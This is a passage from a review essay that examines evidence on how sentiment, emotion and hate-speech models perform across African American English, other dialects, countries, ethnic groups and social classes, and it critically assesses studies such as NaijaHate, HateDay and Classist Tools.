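Part of the gap comes from words that look like swearing. The team measured how strongly each AAE feature predicted people's and models' emotion labels. The n-word had an average effect of 0.17 on the AAE speakers' labels, 0.20 on the models' and 0.29 on the other annotators'. For "ass" as a pronoun or intensifier, the effects were 0.17, 0.24 and 0.21, in the same order. The models' labels for joy, anger and disgust also agreed more closely with the other annotators' labels than with the AAE speakers', as one would expect if outsiders had labelled most of the models' training data.

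The researchers then compared predicted emotions across neighbourhoods, using the models they had run on all 2.7 million tweets. At the median across these models, predicted anger rose with the share of African American residents (a correlation of 0.27) and fell with the share of white residents (−0.51). Predicted joy fell with the share of African American residents (−0.10) and rose with the share of white residents (0.27).

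Some of the pattern could be real, since people in poorer or more heavily policed areas may have more to be angry about, and nobody labelled the tweets of whole neighbourhoods to check. But misreading alone could produce a sizeable difference. If 30% of tweets are angry in each of two neighbourhoods, but dense tweets make up 50% of the total in one and 5% in the other, SpanEmo's extra 35 points of false positives would make the first neighbourhood look about 11 points angrier (0.7 × 0.45 × 35). A map of well-being made this way would partly show differences in dialect.

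### Older sentiment tools

Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, tested three sentiment tools that researchers still use: VADER (2014), TextBlob (2013) and Flair (2018). VADER and TextBlob rely on word lists, while Flair is a trained classifier. The team counted AAE expressions from a published dictionary in tweets, YouTube film reviews and two sets of interviews. After allowing for grammar, vocabulary and meaning, they found that a higher count predicted worse scores in most settings, taking sentiment tools and toxicity detectors together. The effect was stronger online than in the interviews.

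One of their examples is a sentence about friends who are on the porch and never in the house. On a scale from −1 to 1, Flair gave the mainstream version 0.98 and gave −0.73 to a version with AAE spellings and the n-word in place of "friends". VADER and TextBlob scored both versions 0. These equal scores are weak evidence of fairness, because a tool that recognises none of the words in a sentence will give every dialect the same score without detecting any sentiment. VADER also gave 0 to all four of the other example sentences, including "I can't forget you".

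### Do language models rate AAE as more negative?

In *Dialectic Preference Bias in Large Language Models*, Hassan, Khattak and Seyyed-Kalantari (2025) had GPT-4o-mini translate 5,000 tweets from African American English (AAE) into mainstream English, then asked four models from 2024 for the sentiment of both versions. The two versions got different labels for 21% to 28% of tweets, depending on the model. They conclude that the models tend to classify AAE as negative, Llama 3.1 8B most of all.

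The first finding is sound but limited, and the conclusion about negativity is weakly supported. The main evidence is that Llama 3.1 labelled 3,101 of the AAE tweets negative, compared with 2,222 for Claude 3 Haiku and 2,099 for Phi-3-medium. All three models labelled the same AAE tweets, so the counts show that Llama 3.1 labels more tweets negative than the other two do, but they don't show that the dialect is the reason.

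Other counts in the paper do compare the dialects. Llama 3.1 apparently labelled 601 tweets negative in AAE but neutral or positive in mainstream English, while only 94 went from neutral in AAE to negative in mainstream English. That would support the claim, but the paper's counts conflict. Hassan and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 labelled 1,160 AAE tweets positive, but also that 978 of the positive tweets stayed positive and 491 became negative after translation into mainstream English and back, which adds up to 1,469 positive tweets rather than 1,160. If someone swapped the rows and columns of the first table, Llama 3.1 was less negative about AAE than about mainstream English.

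The tweets had no human sentiment labels. In one, the writer thanks the Lord for waking them up and asks for strength because people are irking their nerves. Claude 3 Haiku labeled the AAE version negative and the mainstream version positive. Both labels are defensible, since the tweet expresses gratitude and irritation.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* also found in its larger test that labels often depend on dialect, and it tried a remedy called activation steering. The researchers computed how a model's internal activity differs between AAE and mainstream versions of the same text, then added a little of that difference back while the model was running. On 2,000 new pairs, this raised the share with matching sentiment labels for all six models, for instance from 74% to 86% for Phi-4 (2024) and from 51% to 65% for Llama-3.1-70B (2024). Matching labels aren't necessarily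 correct, since a model that labeled every text neutral would match on every pair.

The closest thing to a sentiment test for newer commercial models again measures whether they detect anger. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 models yes-or-no questions about 20 short messages, each in a mainstream and an AAE version. The models, tested between January and March 2026, included GPT-5 (August 2025) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025). All 19 were more likely to find anger in the AAE version, by 15 percentage points on average, and 18 were more likely to call it toxic, by 9 points.

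The agreement among models from nine organisations is impressive, but the test used only 20 messages, and asking about each one 50 times doesn't make them more varied. The difference in anger was statistically significant for only nine models. Törnberg also built the AAE versions from a list of grammatical features, so they may not sound like real tweets. Without human labels, the gap could mean that models find too much anger in AAE or too little in mainstream English, though the Los Angeles results favour the first explanation.

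### Judgements about the writer

Much of the best-known work on dialect measures what a model associates with the person who wrote a text, not how well it reads the text. A model might rate AAE writers as less educated and still label their tweets correctly, or it might have no such association and mislabel a tweet because it doesn't know a word. Studies of attitudes matter for hiring or housing, but they can't replace a sentiment test.

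The usual method of testing for dialect prejudice is the matched guise. Linguists developed it by playing people recordings in different varieties and asking what the speakers were like. Hofmann and colleagues adapted it for language models in 2024. They gave models tweets with the same meaning in AAE and in mainstream English, and measured how likely the models were to describe the writer with various adjectives. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) reports that the adjectives most of the models linked to AAE were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans researchers had recorded from people since the 1930s. When the prompt named the race instead, the associations were more favourable. Larger models and training on human feedback did not reduce the prejudice against the dialect.

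Abdullah and Orji applied the method to ten open-weight models (which anyone can download) and asked about possible tenants, neighbours and roommates. Text written in AAE made negative adjectives about 17% more probable on average and positive ones about 11% less probable. For roommates, all ten models showed this pattern.

These effects are small compared with the variation between individual cases. The researchers also ran a control in which the person liked either red or blue, and the dialect effects were only modestly larger than the control's. AAE also made some opposite traits more likely at once, such as a roommate being "dirty" (a score of 0.28) and "clean" (0.20). The method may therefore be partly picking up a model's general uncertainty about text that is unusual for it, rather than a stereotype.

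How a question is posed can affect the results more than the choice of model. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models from 2024 rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for 12 traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and aggression. When a model rated each tweet separately, it rated the African American English (AAE) versions less favorably on nearly every trait, usually by a small or moderate amount. When it rated both versions together, the differences generally grew, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3. Telling the models which tweet was in AAE increased the differences further for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. Some other versions of Llama did not show the increase.

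Kondapally and colleagues asked for ratings of the tweet's content, so their ratings of rudeness and aggression are close to judgments of tone. They did not test sentiment labels, but a team that puts fifty tweets in one prompt to save money has good reason to check whether the labels change when it sends each tweet separately.

Törnberg's study shows how easily a check can miss dialect bias. When only the name in a text changed, all 19 models rated people with typically Black names as slightly more hireable than people with typically white names, by 3 points. When only the dialect changed, all 19 rated the AAE writer as less hireable, by 31 points on average. Developers seem to have corrected the bias that auditors look for. A company that tested its model only by changing names would conclude that the model was not biased against Black people, or even that it favored them.

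### A preference for mainstream wording

Language models also tend to predict mainstream English, even right after AAE. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* describes a test in which six models received the first part of a tweet and two possible endings. After an AAE beginning, all six assigned a higher probability to the mainstream ending. This tendency was strongest with double negatives such as "ain't nobody".

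When asked outright which ending was better, most models still chose mainstream English, but Gemma-3 (2025) chose the AAE ending 63% of the time. This exception seems unreliable, because it chose AAE only 43% of the time on the separate set of 2,000 pairs.

This preference matters most when a model edits or continues someone's writing. It relates to sentiment only indirectly. A model that assigns low probability to AAE was presumably trained on less of it, and so had fewer chances to learn what its phrases convey.

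The problem persists in newer models. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) tested models on mathematics, logic and planning problems, rather than sentiment, in both AAE and mainstream English. Every model family tested did worse in AAE, including GPT-5.5 (2026), the newest model in any of these studies.

Yang also tested a popular explanation for the accuracy gap, which is that AAE may be harder to process because models read text in chunks and unusual spellings break into more of them. Yang forced nine smaller models to read letter by letter, so that both dialects were split in the same way. The gap widened for five models and narrowed for four. It evidently comes from what the models learned in training, and a developer can't remove it by changing how the text is split.

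### Australian, British and Indian English

Most of this research compares AAE with mainstream American English, but *BESSTIE* (Srirag, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for sentiment and sarcasm in Australian, British and Indian English. Models do worst on the Indian texts, which the dataset page attributes to more dialect features and more switching between languages. Earlier work from the same project suggests that mild opinions cause the problem, since models handled one-star and five-star Indian reviews well.

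Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026), in *DiaLLM*, used the benchmark to test whether extra training on dialect helps. They trained three small models on about 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from 18 varieties of English, then gave them ordinary training in following instructions. The table gives scores out of 100.

| | Qwen3-8B (2025) | Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | Gemma-3-4B (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
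| Sentiment, before | 86.1 | 87.1 | 85.2 |
| Sentiment, after | 90.2 | 84.7 | 82.5 |
| Sarcasm, before | 37.5 | 38.3 | 34.4 |
| Sarcasm, after | 41.5 | 38.4 | 25.8 |

Only Qwen3 clearly improved. The training made the other two models slightly worse at sentiment, so training on more varieties does not guarantee that a model will read them better.

Painter and colleagues also tuned separate copies of each model, each for a single variety of English. The model evidently mattered as much as the variety. Qwen3's copies scored between 88 and 90 on sentiment for every variety. Gemma-3's scored 85 for Australian English, 83 for Northern British and 78 for Indian, while Llama's weakest copy was the one for Northern British.

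The sarcasm scores are the more worrying part of the table, because a model that misses sarcasm will probably count a complaint, such as a sarcastic "great job", as praise. Sarcasm also relies on shared expectations about what nobody could seriously mean, so it is likely to differ between groups.

### Arabic and German dialects

Similar preferences appear in other languages, though the evidence concerns wording and attitudes, not sentiment. In *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others*, Eida, Dolan and colleagues (2026) compared the prestigious Arabic of Cairo with Sa'idi, Egypt's second most spoken dialect. They took Sa'idi sentences and changed features, usually just one, to the Cairene form. Four of the five models assigned the highest probability to the Cairene version about 80% of the time, even though the rest of the sentence was still Sa'idi. Llama 3.1 8B (2024) did so about 50% of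 the time.

A third version had a meaningless form in the same place. When the Cairene version came first, models ranked Sa'idi above the nonsense version in about 90% of cases. They had therefore learned to recognise Sa'idi as real Arabic, but still favoured the Cairene version. Sa'idi wording also tended to lower their scores on general-knowledge questions, by amounts that varied between models.

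*AI language models show bias against regional German dialects* (AIhub, 2025) reports on a study by researchers in Mainz, Hamburg and Washington. Models including GPT-5 (2025) and Llama rated speakers of regional dialects less favourably than speakers of Standard German. Many speakers of Bavarian or Alemannic dialects are white and live in prosperous regions, so racial prejudice can't be the whole explanation for how models treat dialects. A dialect's low prestige in writing may be enough to make models rate its speakers less favourably.

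## Do models work equally well across countries and cultural groups?

Hate-speech detectors get very different scores on random tweets from different countries, but much of the difference may come from how rare hate speech is in each country rather than how well the models classify its tweets. For sentiment, the best evidence is a study of Google Maps reviews, in which ordinary models classified some ethnic groups' complaints more accurately than others'. Both results are weaker evidence about culture than the research on African American English (AAE) is about dialect, because culture is harder to test.

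### When the right label depends on the writer

If a model misreads a dialect word such as "finna", an AAE speaker can explain what it means, but nobody can look up how angry "slightly disappointing" is, because that depends on who wrote it. In a restaurant review, it could be damning from someone brought up to think complaining is rude, or a minor complaint about cold chips from someone blunter. Both reviewers use the same standard English, so a model that uses only the words has to give both reviews the same label and will be wrong about one of them.

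People in different countries can also feel differently about the same event. *Sentiment analysis of cultural differences in online comments on popular news* (2025) compares three language models with native speakers on Czech and Ukrainian comments about the war in Ukraine, politics, health and natural disasters. A reader in Prague might see a flat comment that a town has lost its power station as news, while the Ukrainian who wrote it might feel a personal loss. Even with native speakers as the standard, this comparison can't isolate culture. A model that did worse on the Ukrainian comments might have misinterpreted how Ukrainians express feelings, or it might just be worse at processing Ukrainian.

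How to compare a model's performance across cultures depends on what the labels are meant to record. If they record what the writer felt, each post has one right answer, and an annotator from another culture who reads it differently is mistaken. If they record whether a post is offensive, readers in two countries can disagree without either being wrong, and someone has to decide whose reaction counts. Suppose annotators from two cultures agree on 85 of 100 posts. A model that matches the first group perfectly would score 85% against the second. Testers who used labels from only one group would miss this 15-point gap, and they could not get the model to score 100% against both.

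### Random tweets from Nigeria

Most work on countries concerns hate speech, meaning attacks on people for belonging to a religious, ethnic or other group. Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) collected 2.2 billion tweets for *NAIJAHATE* from 2.8 million users whose profiles gave a Nigerian location. About 77% of the tweets were in English and 7% in Nigerian Pidgin, a creole based on English. The annotators were four Nigerians, one each from the Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Fulani ethnic groups, and three of them labelled each annotated tweet.

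For training, the team labelled about 1,600 tweets chosen with the help of keywords and about 2,400 that a model had rated as likely to be hateful. For testing, it held back some of these and also labelled 1,965 tweets that various models had scored highly and 29,999 drawn at random. Half of the high-scoring tweets were hateful, compared with only 49 (0.16%) of the random ones.

The models' results are average precision scores. To calculate average precision, you sort the tweets from the highest hate score to the lowest. For each hateful tweet, you find the share of tweets up to and including it that are hateful, then average those shares. For example, if the only two hateful tweets come first and fourth, the shares are 100% and 50%, so the average precision is 75%. A perfect ordering scores 100%, and a random one scores roughly the share of hateful tweets in the set, which is close to zero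 for random Nigerian tweets.

| Model | Training labels | High-scoring tweets (%) | Random tweets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | None (prompted) | 60.3 | 3.1 |
| Perspective | Not public | 60.2 | 4.3 |
| XLM-T | US posts | 51.8 | 0.6 |
| XLM-T | NaijaHate | 84.5 | 22.5 |
| BERTweet | NaijaHate | 88.5 | 34.0 |
| NaijaXLM-T | NaijaHate | 89.3 | 33.7 |

(XLM-T and BERTweet are relatives of BERT with training on tweets. The team built NaijaXLM-T by training a similar model further on its 2.2 billion Nigerian tweets.)

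Much of the drop from one column to the next occurs because precision falls when hateful posts are rarer. English hate-speech datasets are about 31% hateful on average. If a detector finds 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 1% of the others, 97% of its flags would be correct on such a dataset and 11% on random Nigerian tweets.

The rest of the fall probably comes from differences in the hateful tweets themselves. In the random sample, 94% of the hateful tweets contained none of the team's 134 keywords, some of which were associated with hate and some of which named groups that are often attacked. A test set collected by keyword therefore leaves out most of the hateful tweets a detector would have to find.

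Comparing models on the same tweets avoids the arithmetic problem, and the two XLM-T rows are the most useful in the table for this. The model is the same in both, but its average precision on random tweets was 0.6% after training on US posts and 22.5% after training on Nigerian ones. Tonneau and colleagues found that the US-trained version, unlike the Nigerian-trained one, gave very high hate scores to a Hausa greeting meaning "How are you", because one of its words is spelled like an American slur for Jews. The comparison slightly favors the Nigerian-trained version, since its training and test labels followed the same instructions.

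Training on Nigerian tweets did not always help, though. XLM-T scored 3.3% after training on a collection about hatred of Fulani herdsmen, and 1.9% after training on one about a protest movement and an election. Training on the first collection left the model poor at spotting other kinds of hatred, such as hatred of women. So a developer can't assume that data from the right country will cover what people there write.

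### One day of Twitter, country by country

Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HATEDAY*, applied the same approach more widely, using Pfeffer and colleagues' nearly complete collection of tweets from one day in September 2022. They randomly drew 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and another 20,000 for each of four countries where people tweet mainly in English (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States). Three people labelled each of the 240,000 tweets.

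On average, 0.7% of tweets were hateful. Average precision across models was 9.4% on these samples, compared with 40% on existing academic datasets and 87.2% on HateCheck, a set of short test cases written to probe known weaknesses of detectors. HateCheck results therefore greatly overstate how well the models detect hate speech in these samples.

The table shows the results for the four countries. "Best local classifier" means the best freely available classifier built for that country. The last column shows the share of flags that would be correct for a hypothetical detector that, in every country, finds 60% of hateful tweets and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

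| | Hateful tweets (%) | Llama 3.1 8B | Best local classifier | Perspective | Invented detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.7 | 13.4 | 7.8 | 42.9 | 51 |
| United States | 0.5 | 4.9 | 9.8 | 12.3 | 23 |
| Nigeria | 0.3 | 2.6 | 30.9 | 8.6 | 15 |
| Kenya | 0.2 | 1.5 | none | 9.1 | 11 |

Perspective may well treat the four countries differently, but these scores are not good evidence of it. Perspective is an American tool, yet its score for India is more than three times its score for the United States. The invented detector has identical error rates everywhere and produces much the same pattern, because India had the most hate to find. The two columns shouldn't match exactly, since average precision and the share of correct flags are different measures.

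Tonneau and colleagues prefer the explanation that hate has different targets in different places, and that existing datasets cover some targets better than others. In India, 41% of hate was about religion, mostly aimed at Muslims, while in German tweets 66% was about politics. Academic datasets contain a lot of religious hate but little political hate. Across the twelve samples, models did better where the targets in existing datasets resembled those in real tweets (a correlation of 0.76), and the number of labelled examples available made no detectable difference. This explanation is plausible, and it would account for why English and the United States did so badly despite having the most data. But there are only twelve samples, and India has both a good match and the most hate, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes to its high score.

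The study also estimates how much hate moderators would catch if they reviewed the 10% of tweets with the highest scores, a measure that depends less on how common hate is. They would catch between 70% and 90% of it for most languages and countries, but 40% for Turkish. The lower figure for Turkish makes sense, since the best detector available was Perspective, which doesn't officially support the language.

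The study also reports that average precision was 23.1% for the five European languages and 9.3% for Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. French and Spanish raise the European average, while English scored 10.1%, close to Arabic's 10.2%.

Differences within a row are more reliable than those between rows, because the models in a row are tested on the same tweets. In Nigeria the local classifier beat Perspective by 30.9 to 8.6. Some of that advantage may be artificial, since the instructions for annotators drew on those used for the Nigerian classifier's training data. In India the local classifiers lost by 7.8 to 42.9, so a model built for a country does not always beat a general one there.

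Kenya's figures are very uncertain, because its sample contained just 31 hateful tweets. If a detector found 80% of those, the margin of error would be about 14 points either way. Both studies tested models from 2024 or earlier, and the language models in HateDay were small, so the results don't show how the best models of 2026 would perform.

Rarity should matter less for sentiment. If negative posts were as common as negative vaccine mentions are in METS-CoV, 89% of the hypothetical detector's flags would be right, compared with 78% if they were half as common. That gap is still large enough that a tester comparing countries should report false positive and false negative rates instead of precision.

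### How the annotation hides disagreement

Both hate-speech teams gave their annotators long guidelines and told them to follow these strictly, whatever they personally thought. This is sensible for comparing countries, because "hateful" then means roughly the same thing in Nairobi and in Berlin. But the data can't show whether people in the two cities would disagree about what is hateful if they went by their own views.

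In HateDay, all three annotators agreed on 93.4% of tweets. Because most tweets are obviously harmless, agreement could be this high even if the annotators disagreed on nearly every hateful one. For languages spoken in many countries, such as English, Arabic and French, the team mixed the annotators' origins as much as it could. But labels were decided by majority vote, so when a phrase is an attack in only one of the three annotators' countries, the other two can outvote that annotator.

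Different models had trouble with the same tweets. Tweets that only some annotators considered hateful were overrepresented among those the best detectors missed, so some of the misses may reflect disagreement about what counts as hate rather than a failure to understand the tweet.

### Finding a country's problem words without any labels

Labelling 20,000 tweets per country takes a lot of work, most of it spent on harmless tweets. Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, developed a way to look for a model's country-specific errors without labelled tweets. They tested Perspective, which scores toxicity from 0 to 1. Their examples from India include scores that are too high and scores that are too low.

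| Text | Score | Same text with a substitute | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are a Tamilian!" | 0.74 | "Californian" | 0.17 |
| A prayer for "muslims" who are suffering | 0.67 | "people" | 0.36 |
| A complaint about "presstitutes" | 0.18 | "prostitutes in the press" | 0.71 |
| A Hindi insult, then "let it go!" | 0.10 | The English equivalent | 0.97 |

Perspective treats the name of a group as an insult in the first two rows. In the last two, it misses insults that any Indian Twitter user would probably recognise.

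To find such words systematically, the team took 73 million tweets posted in 2018 and 2019 from India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Jamaica, Mexico and the Philippines. The tweets were part of a random 10% sample of Twitter.

1. Perspective scores the tweets, and the researchers look for words that are unusually common in the tweets it considers toxic, one country at a time. A word that appears once, in a toxic tweet, would look perfectly toxic, so the calculation pulls rare words back towards their expected frequency.

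2. This produces a lot of ordinary swearing, which is common in toxic tweets everywhere. The researchers therefore compare the countries, using the same number of toxic tweets from each, and keep only words that are more frequent in one country than chance would explain. Between 260 words (Jamaica) and 666 (India) were left.

3. A word might be on the list because it raises the score, or because it happens to turn up near other words that do. To separate the two, the researchers put each noun or name into 33 prepared sentences in place of "person", such as "I am going to the movies with a person". The sentences range from harmless to hostile, and Perspective scores every version.

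4. Software sorts the words into four clusters by how they change the 33 scores.

5. People from each country rate a selection of the words as inoffensive, sometimes offensive or highly offensive.

Using a range of sentences in step 3 was clever because it revealed differences that an average over all 33 would have blurred. A strong insult pushed every sentence to a high score, however friendly the rest of it was. Words like "muslim" and "feminist" raised scores most in sentences that were neither clearly friendly nor clearly hostile, which suggests that Perspective treated them as signs of possible toxicity. A third cluster contained words with a weaker effect, including some slurs particular to one country. Words in the fourth hardly changed the scores. Many of these were harmless, but one was "congi", a slur for supporters of India's Congress party that Perspective apparently didn't recognize.

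The team recruited 25 raters per country and collected five ratings for each of 250 words. Raters in India found the cluster of words that includes "muslim" and "feminist" no more offensive than the words that hardly changed Perspective's scores. This supports the view that Perspective's scores should not have changed in response to the words in that cluster.

Nigerians did not follow the pattern. They rated their version of the suspicious cluster as more offensive than the cluster that hardly changed the scores, and slightly more offensive than the one with a weaker effect. Ghosh and colleagues take this as a sign that people inside a community judge words differently from outsiders, and so should be asked. They may be right, but the Nigerian cluster included "maggot" and "junkie" along with "feminist" and "africans", and most people anywhere would find "maggot" insulting. The software may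 have put insults and harmless words in the same cluster.

The method needs few resources and finds words that nobody would have thought to list, but it does not give an error rate. A team could learn that Perspective gives tweets containing "Tamilian" toxicity scores that are too high, but not how many tweets this affects. The method also starts from tweets that Perspective already scores as toxic, so it finds a local slur only if the slur often appears beside words that raise the score. It would miss slurs that people mostly use in otherwise polite sentences. This is a serious gap because those slurs are the most likely to get past a detector.

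Google has updated Perspective since then, so its scores may now differ from those in the table. But in two later studies, NaijaHate and HateDay, Perspective did far worse for Nigeria than a classifier trained on Nigerian tweets.

The procedure could also be used for tasks other than toxicity detection. For example, a team could start from tweets that a sentiment model labels negative, find the words typical of those tweets in each country, and ask local people which words express a negative feeling.

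### One-star reviews from eight ethnic groups

*‘Slightly disappointing’ vs. ‘worst sh** ever’* (2025) tests sentiment analysis on a large collection of Google Maps reviews by people from eight ethnic groups. The groups' wording differed most in one-star reviews, and less in five-star reviews and those with two to four stars, which the study treats as neutral. Models that ignored ethnicity therefore had the most trouble with negative reviews, and were more accurate for some groups than for others.

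If that holds beyond restaurants and hotels, it is a problem for the most important uses of sentiment analysis. Health departments and city councils most need to detect complaints, and the groups differ in how they complain, while their praise seems fairly similar.

Star ratings have a big advantage over annotators' labels because the reviewer chooses the stars, so no outsider has to guess what the reviewer felt. But people may not all use stars the same way. If members of one group give one star to any bad meal and members of another give it only when a meal causes food poisoning, the first group's one-star reviews will describe milder experiences in milder words. A model could then look less accurate for the first group partly because of this difference.

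The study's remedy is to train the model first on balanced data, so that no group's way of writing dominates, and then to train it further in a way that takes ethnicity into account. This reduced the differences between groups and improved overall performance.

Making a model fairer doesn't have to make it less accurate. Suppose that "slightly disappointing" comes with a one-star rating in 70% of one group's uses and 20% of another's. In data balanced between the two groups, it comes with one star 45% of the time, so a model that ignores the group does best by never predicting one star. It is then wrong about 70% of the first group's uses and 20% of the second's, or 45% overall. A model that takes the group into account can predict one star for the first group only, which makes it wrong about 30% of the first group's uses and 20% of the second's, or 25% overall. Neither balancing the data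 nor adding more random data can achieve this alone, because a model that ignores the group still makes the same prediction for both.

This comparison requires knowing each reviewer's group. Google Maps shows reviewers' names but not their ethnicities, so the labels in a collection this large almost certainly came from software that guesses ethnicity from names. Hafner, Peifer and Hafner (2023), in *Equal accuracy for Andrew and Abubakar*, describe one such tool, N2E, which they built after finding that three existing tools were more accurate for some groups than for others.

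### Is a country or an ethnicity a culture?

The results so far compare countries, which may not tell us how well models work across cultures. In Nigeria, Tonneau and colleagues hired annotators from four ethnic groups because the country has no single culture that one person could represent. Much of the hate they found was between Nigerians, with northerners, southerners and easterners attacking each other. A score for "Nigeria" therefore averages over people with different religions and first languages. The country label is also imprecise because it comes from what users typed into their profiles, and someone who moved from Lagos to London may never have updated theirs.

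Ethnicity inferred from a name can be misleading. A reviewer called Zhang might have arrived from Chengdu last year, or might come from a family that has lived in Manchester for generations and complain in the same way as other locals. Hafner and colleagues regard ethnicity as a social construct and warn that name-based tools can give people a label they would reject. They think the tools are still worth using to uncover inequality, but only to describe large groups and never to draw conclusions about one person. A sentiment model that adjusts its interpretation of each review to the reviewer's supposed ethnicity conflicts with this advice, because it draws a conclusion about what one person means by a phrase such as "slightly disappointing".

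Ethnic labels are only a loose stand-in for culture, but the gaps they reveal can still be real. A loose stand-in tends to make a cultural gap look too small. Suppose a model recognises 60% of complaints written in a reserved style and 80% of all others. If 70% of one ethnic group and 20% of another write in the reserved style, the model will recognise 66% of the first group's complaints and 76% of the second's. The gap between styles is 20 points, but the gap between ethnic groups is only 10. Finding no gap between two ethnic groups is therefore weak evidence that a model works equally well across cultures.

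A gap between groups can also have causes other than culture. The groups may review different kinds of business, or one may include more people writing in a second language. The countries in HateDay differed in how much hate they had and whom it attacked. In BESSTIE's sentiment scores for Indian English, the cause is similarly unclear because dialect, culture and the mix of ratings all differ at once. To show that culture is responsible, a researcher would need to compare people who write about the same thing in the same variety of the language and ask them what they meant.

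Whether it matters that a country contains many cultures depends on the decision. A platform that wants to use a detector in Kenya needs its error rates on Kenyan posts, however many cultures Kenya has. The platform should also check whether those rates are higher for some Kenyans than for others. Someone who claims that a model misunderstands Kenyan culture needs much more evidence than a country score.

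## Does a writer's income or class affect how well models work?

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether sentiment models are less accurate on posts by people with lower incomes or less education. Two findings give reason to expect a gap, but both are indirect and weaker than they first appear. People in richer and poorer neighbourhoods write slightly differently, and some language tools, though not sentiment models, seem to do worse on the speech of lower-class characters in film and television.

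### Neighbourhood income and standard French

Levy Abitbol, Karsai and colleagues (2018), in *Socioeconomic Dependencies of Linguistic Patterns in Twitter*, linked French tweets to official income maps. From 170 million tweets posted between 2014 and 2017, they selected 110,369 users in France with exact GPS coordinates and treated each user's most frequent location as home. They then assigned each user the average income, share of residents who owned property, and population density of the nearest 200-metre square on a national map, taking high density as a sign of lower status.

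The team measured three features of these users' French. The first was whether they kept the "ne" in negations such as "je ne fume pas" (I don't smoke), which is standard but which many people drop. The second was whether they wrote the plural ending, usually a silent "s" or "x" that is easy to forget. The third was vocabulary, measured as the number of different words a person used divided by their number of tweets. Users in higher-status squares generally used more standard forms and a more varied vocabulary. The table shows R², the share of the variation in each feature that a straight line based on the neighbourhood figure accounts for.

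| | Income | Property ownership | Population density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full negation | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Plural endings | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Vocabulary | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

These numbers describe averages, because the team sorted users into 20 to 50 bands and averaged each band before fitting the lines. With 30 equal bands, each average would cover about 3,700 people, and nearly all the differences between individuals would cancel out. Income could account for only a thousandth of the variation between individuals and still produce an R² of nearly 0.8 between bands. Levy Abitbol and colleagues warn that the correlations hold only for groups.

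The two highest values are for population density, which had no correlation with income among these users. These values may therefore reflect differences between crowded and uncrowded places more than differences in class.

It is also unclear how much these features affect sentiment. A missing plural "s" shouldn't change the sentiment of a tweet. A missing "ne" could matter more because negation can reverse sentiment, but "j'aime pas" (I don't like) is so common in informal French that a model's training tweets would include many examples.

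Users active in the daytime lived in richer areas, on average, than those active at night. A team that collected tweets only during office hours could therefore unintentionally skew its sample toward richer authors.

### Grammar and income in England and Wales

*When Dialects Collide* (Louf, Ramasco and colleagues, 2023) compared the rate of grammar mistakes in tweets with average income across 4,879 areas of England and Wales, each with between 5,000 and 15,000 residents. The study used LanguageTool, a free grammar checker, to find mistakes in tweets from 131,402 users.

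Richer areas had fewer grammar mistakes, with a correlation of −0.25, so income accounted for about 6% of the variation between areas. This may overstate the relationship between income and mistakes, since the team chose grammar partly because it had the strongest negative correlation of any type of mistake. The correlation for punctuation was −0.09, and people in richer areas made slightly more mistakes with capital letters (0.11).

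The link between income and grammar varied a lot between cities, from −0.08 in Sheffield to −0.49 in Bristol. To find out why, the researchers divided the areas of each city into five income classes and used tweet locations to measure how often people visited areas of a different class from their own. In cities where the classes mixed more, grammar depended less on income. The study covered only eight cities, so adding a few more could easily change the pattern. If it holds, a model's performance might differ between classes in one city and hardly at all in another, so a fairness check in Bristol would be of little use to a council in Sheffield.

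### Lower-class characters in film and television

*Classist Tools*, by Cercas Curry, Talat and colleagues (2024), is the best-known study of class and model performance. They collected 95,000 lines of dialogue from 19 American and British shows and films, including *The Wire*, *The Sopranos*, *Downton Abbey* and *Trainspotting*. They tested speech recognition, language models and grammar correction, but not sentiment analysis.

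The researchers assigned class to whole shows, based on the main characters, because they couldn't reliably identify who spoke each line. They labelled *The Sopranos* lower-class and *Downton Abbey* "upper, low", so the earl and the kitchen maid have the same label. The team expects that labelling each character would make the differences clearer, but nobody has tested this.

All three speech recognition tools tended to make fewer errors on American shows about higher-class characters and on shows about white characters. This is the study's most consistent result, but it may depend on accents and background noise, which don't affect tweets.

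For language models, the team measured perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for a model to predict. These are the averages for the American shows.

| Class of main characters | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 275 | 329 |
| Lower and middle | 343 | – |
| Middle | 229 | – |
| Middle and upper | 206 | 260 |
| Upper | 302 | – |

Cercas Curry and colleagues conclude that lower status leads to higher perplexity. Most of their table fits this, but upper-class white characters were harder to predict than lower-class ones. A likely reason is that some rows rest on a single show. By the study's labels, *Arrested Development* is the only white upper-class American show, *Sex and the City* the only one in the middle-and-upper row and *Big Little Lies* the only one in the middle row. Differences between these rows could come from genre as well as class, since *Arrested Development*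 is an absurd comedy and *Big Little Lies* is a drama about a murder. Having thousands of lines from each show doesn't solve this, because they are no more independent than tweets by a single author.

The evidence on grammar correction is mixed. The tools made the smallest changes to upper-class dialogue, but there was no steady trend across the other classes. The researchers also report that the tools corrected lower-class lines more often, but they describe this as a count of corrected lines. Lower-class shows supplied more than twice as many lines as upper-class ones, so a higher count would be expected even if the tools corrected both at the same rate.

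Some individual corrections are more worrying than the averages. One tool changed a line from *Trainspotting* about being "off the skag", Scottish slang for heroin, to "off the grid". Correcting the spelling and grammar of posts before analysing their sentiment could therefore remove the good news that someone has stopped using heroin.

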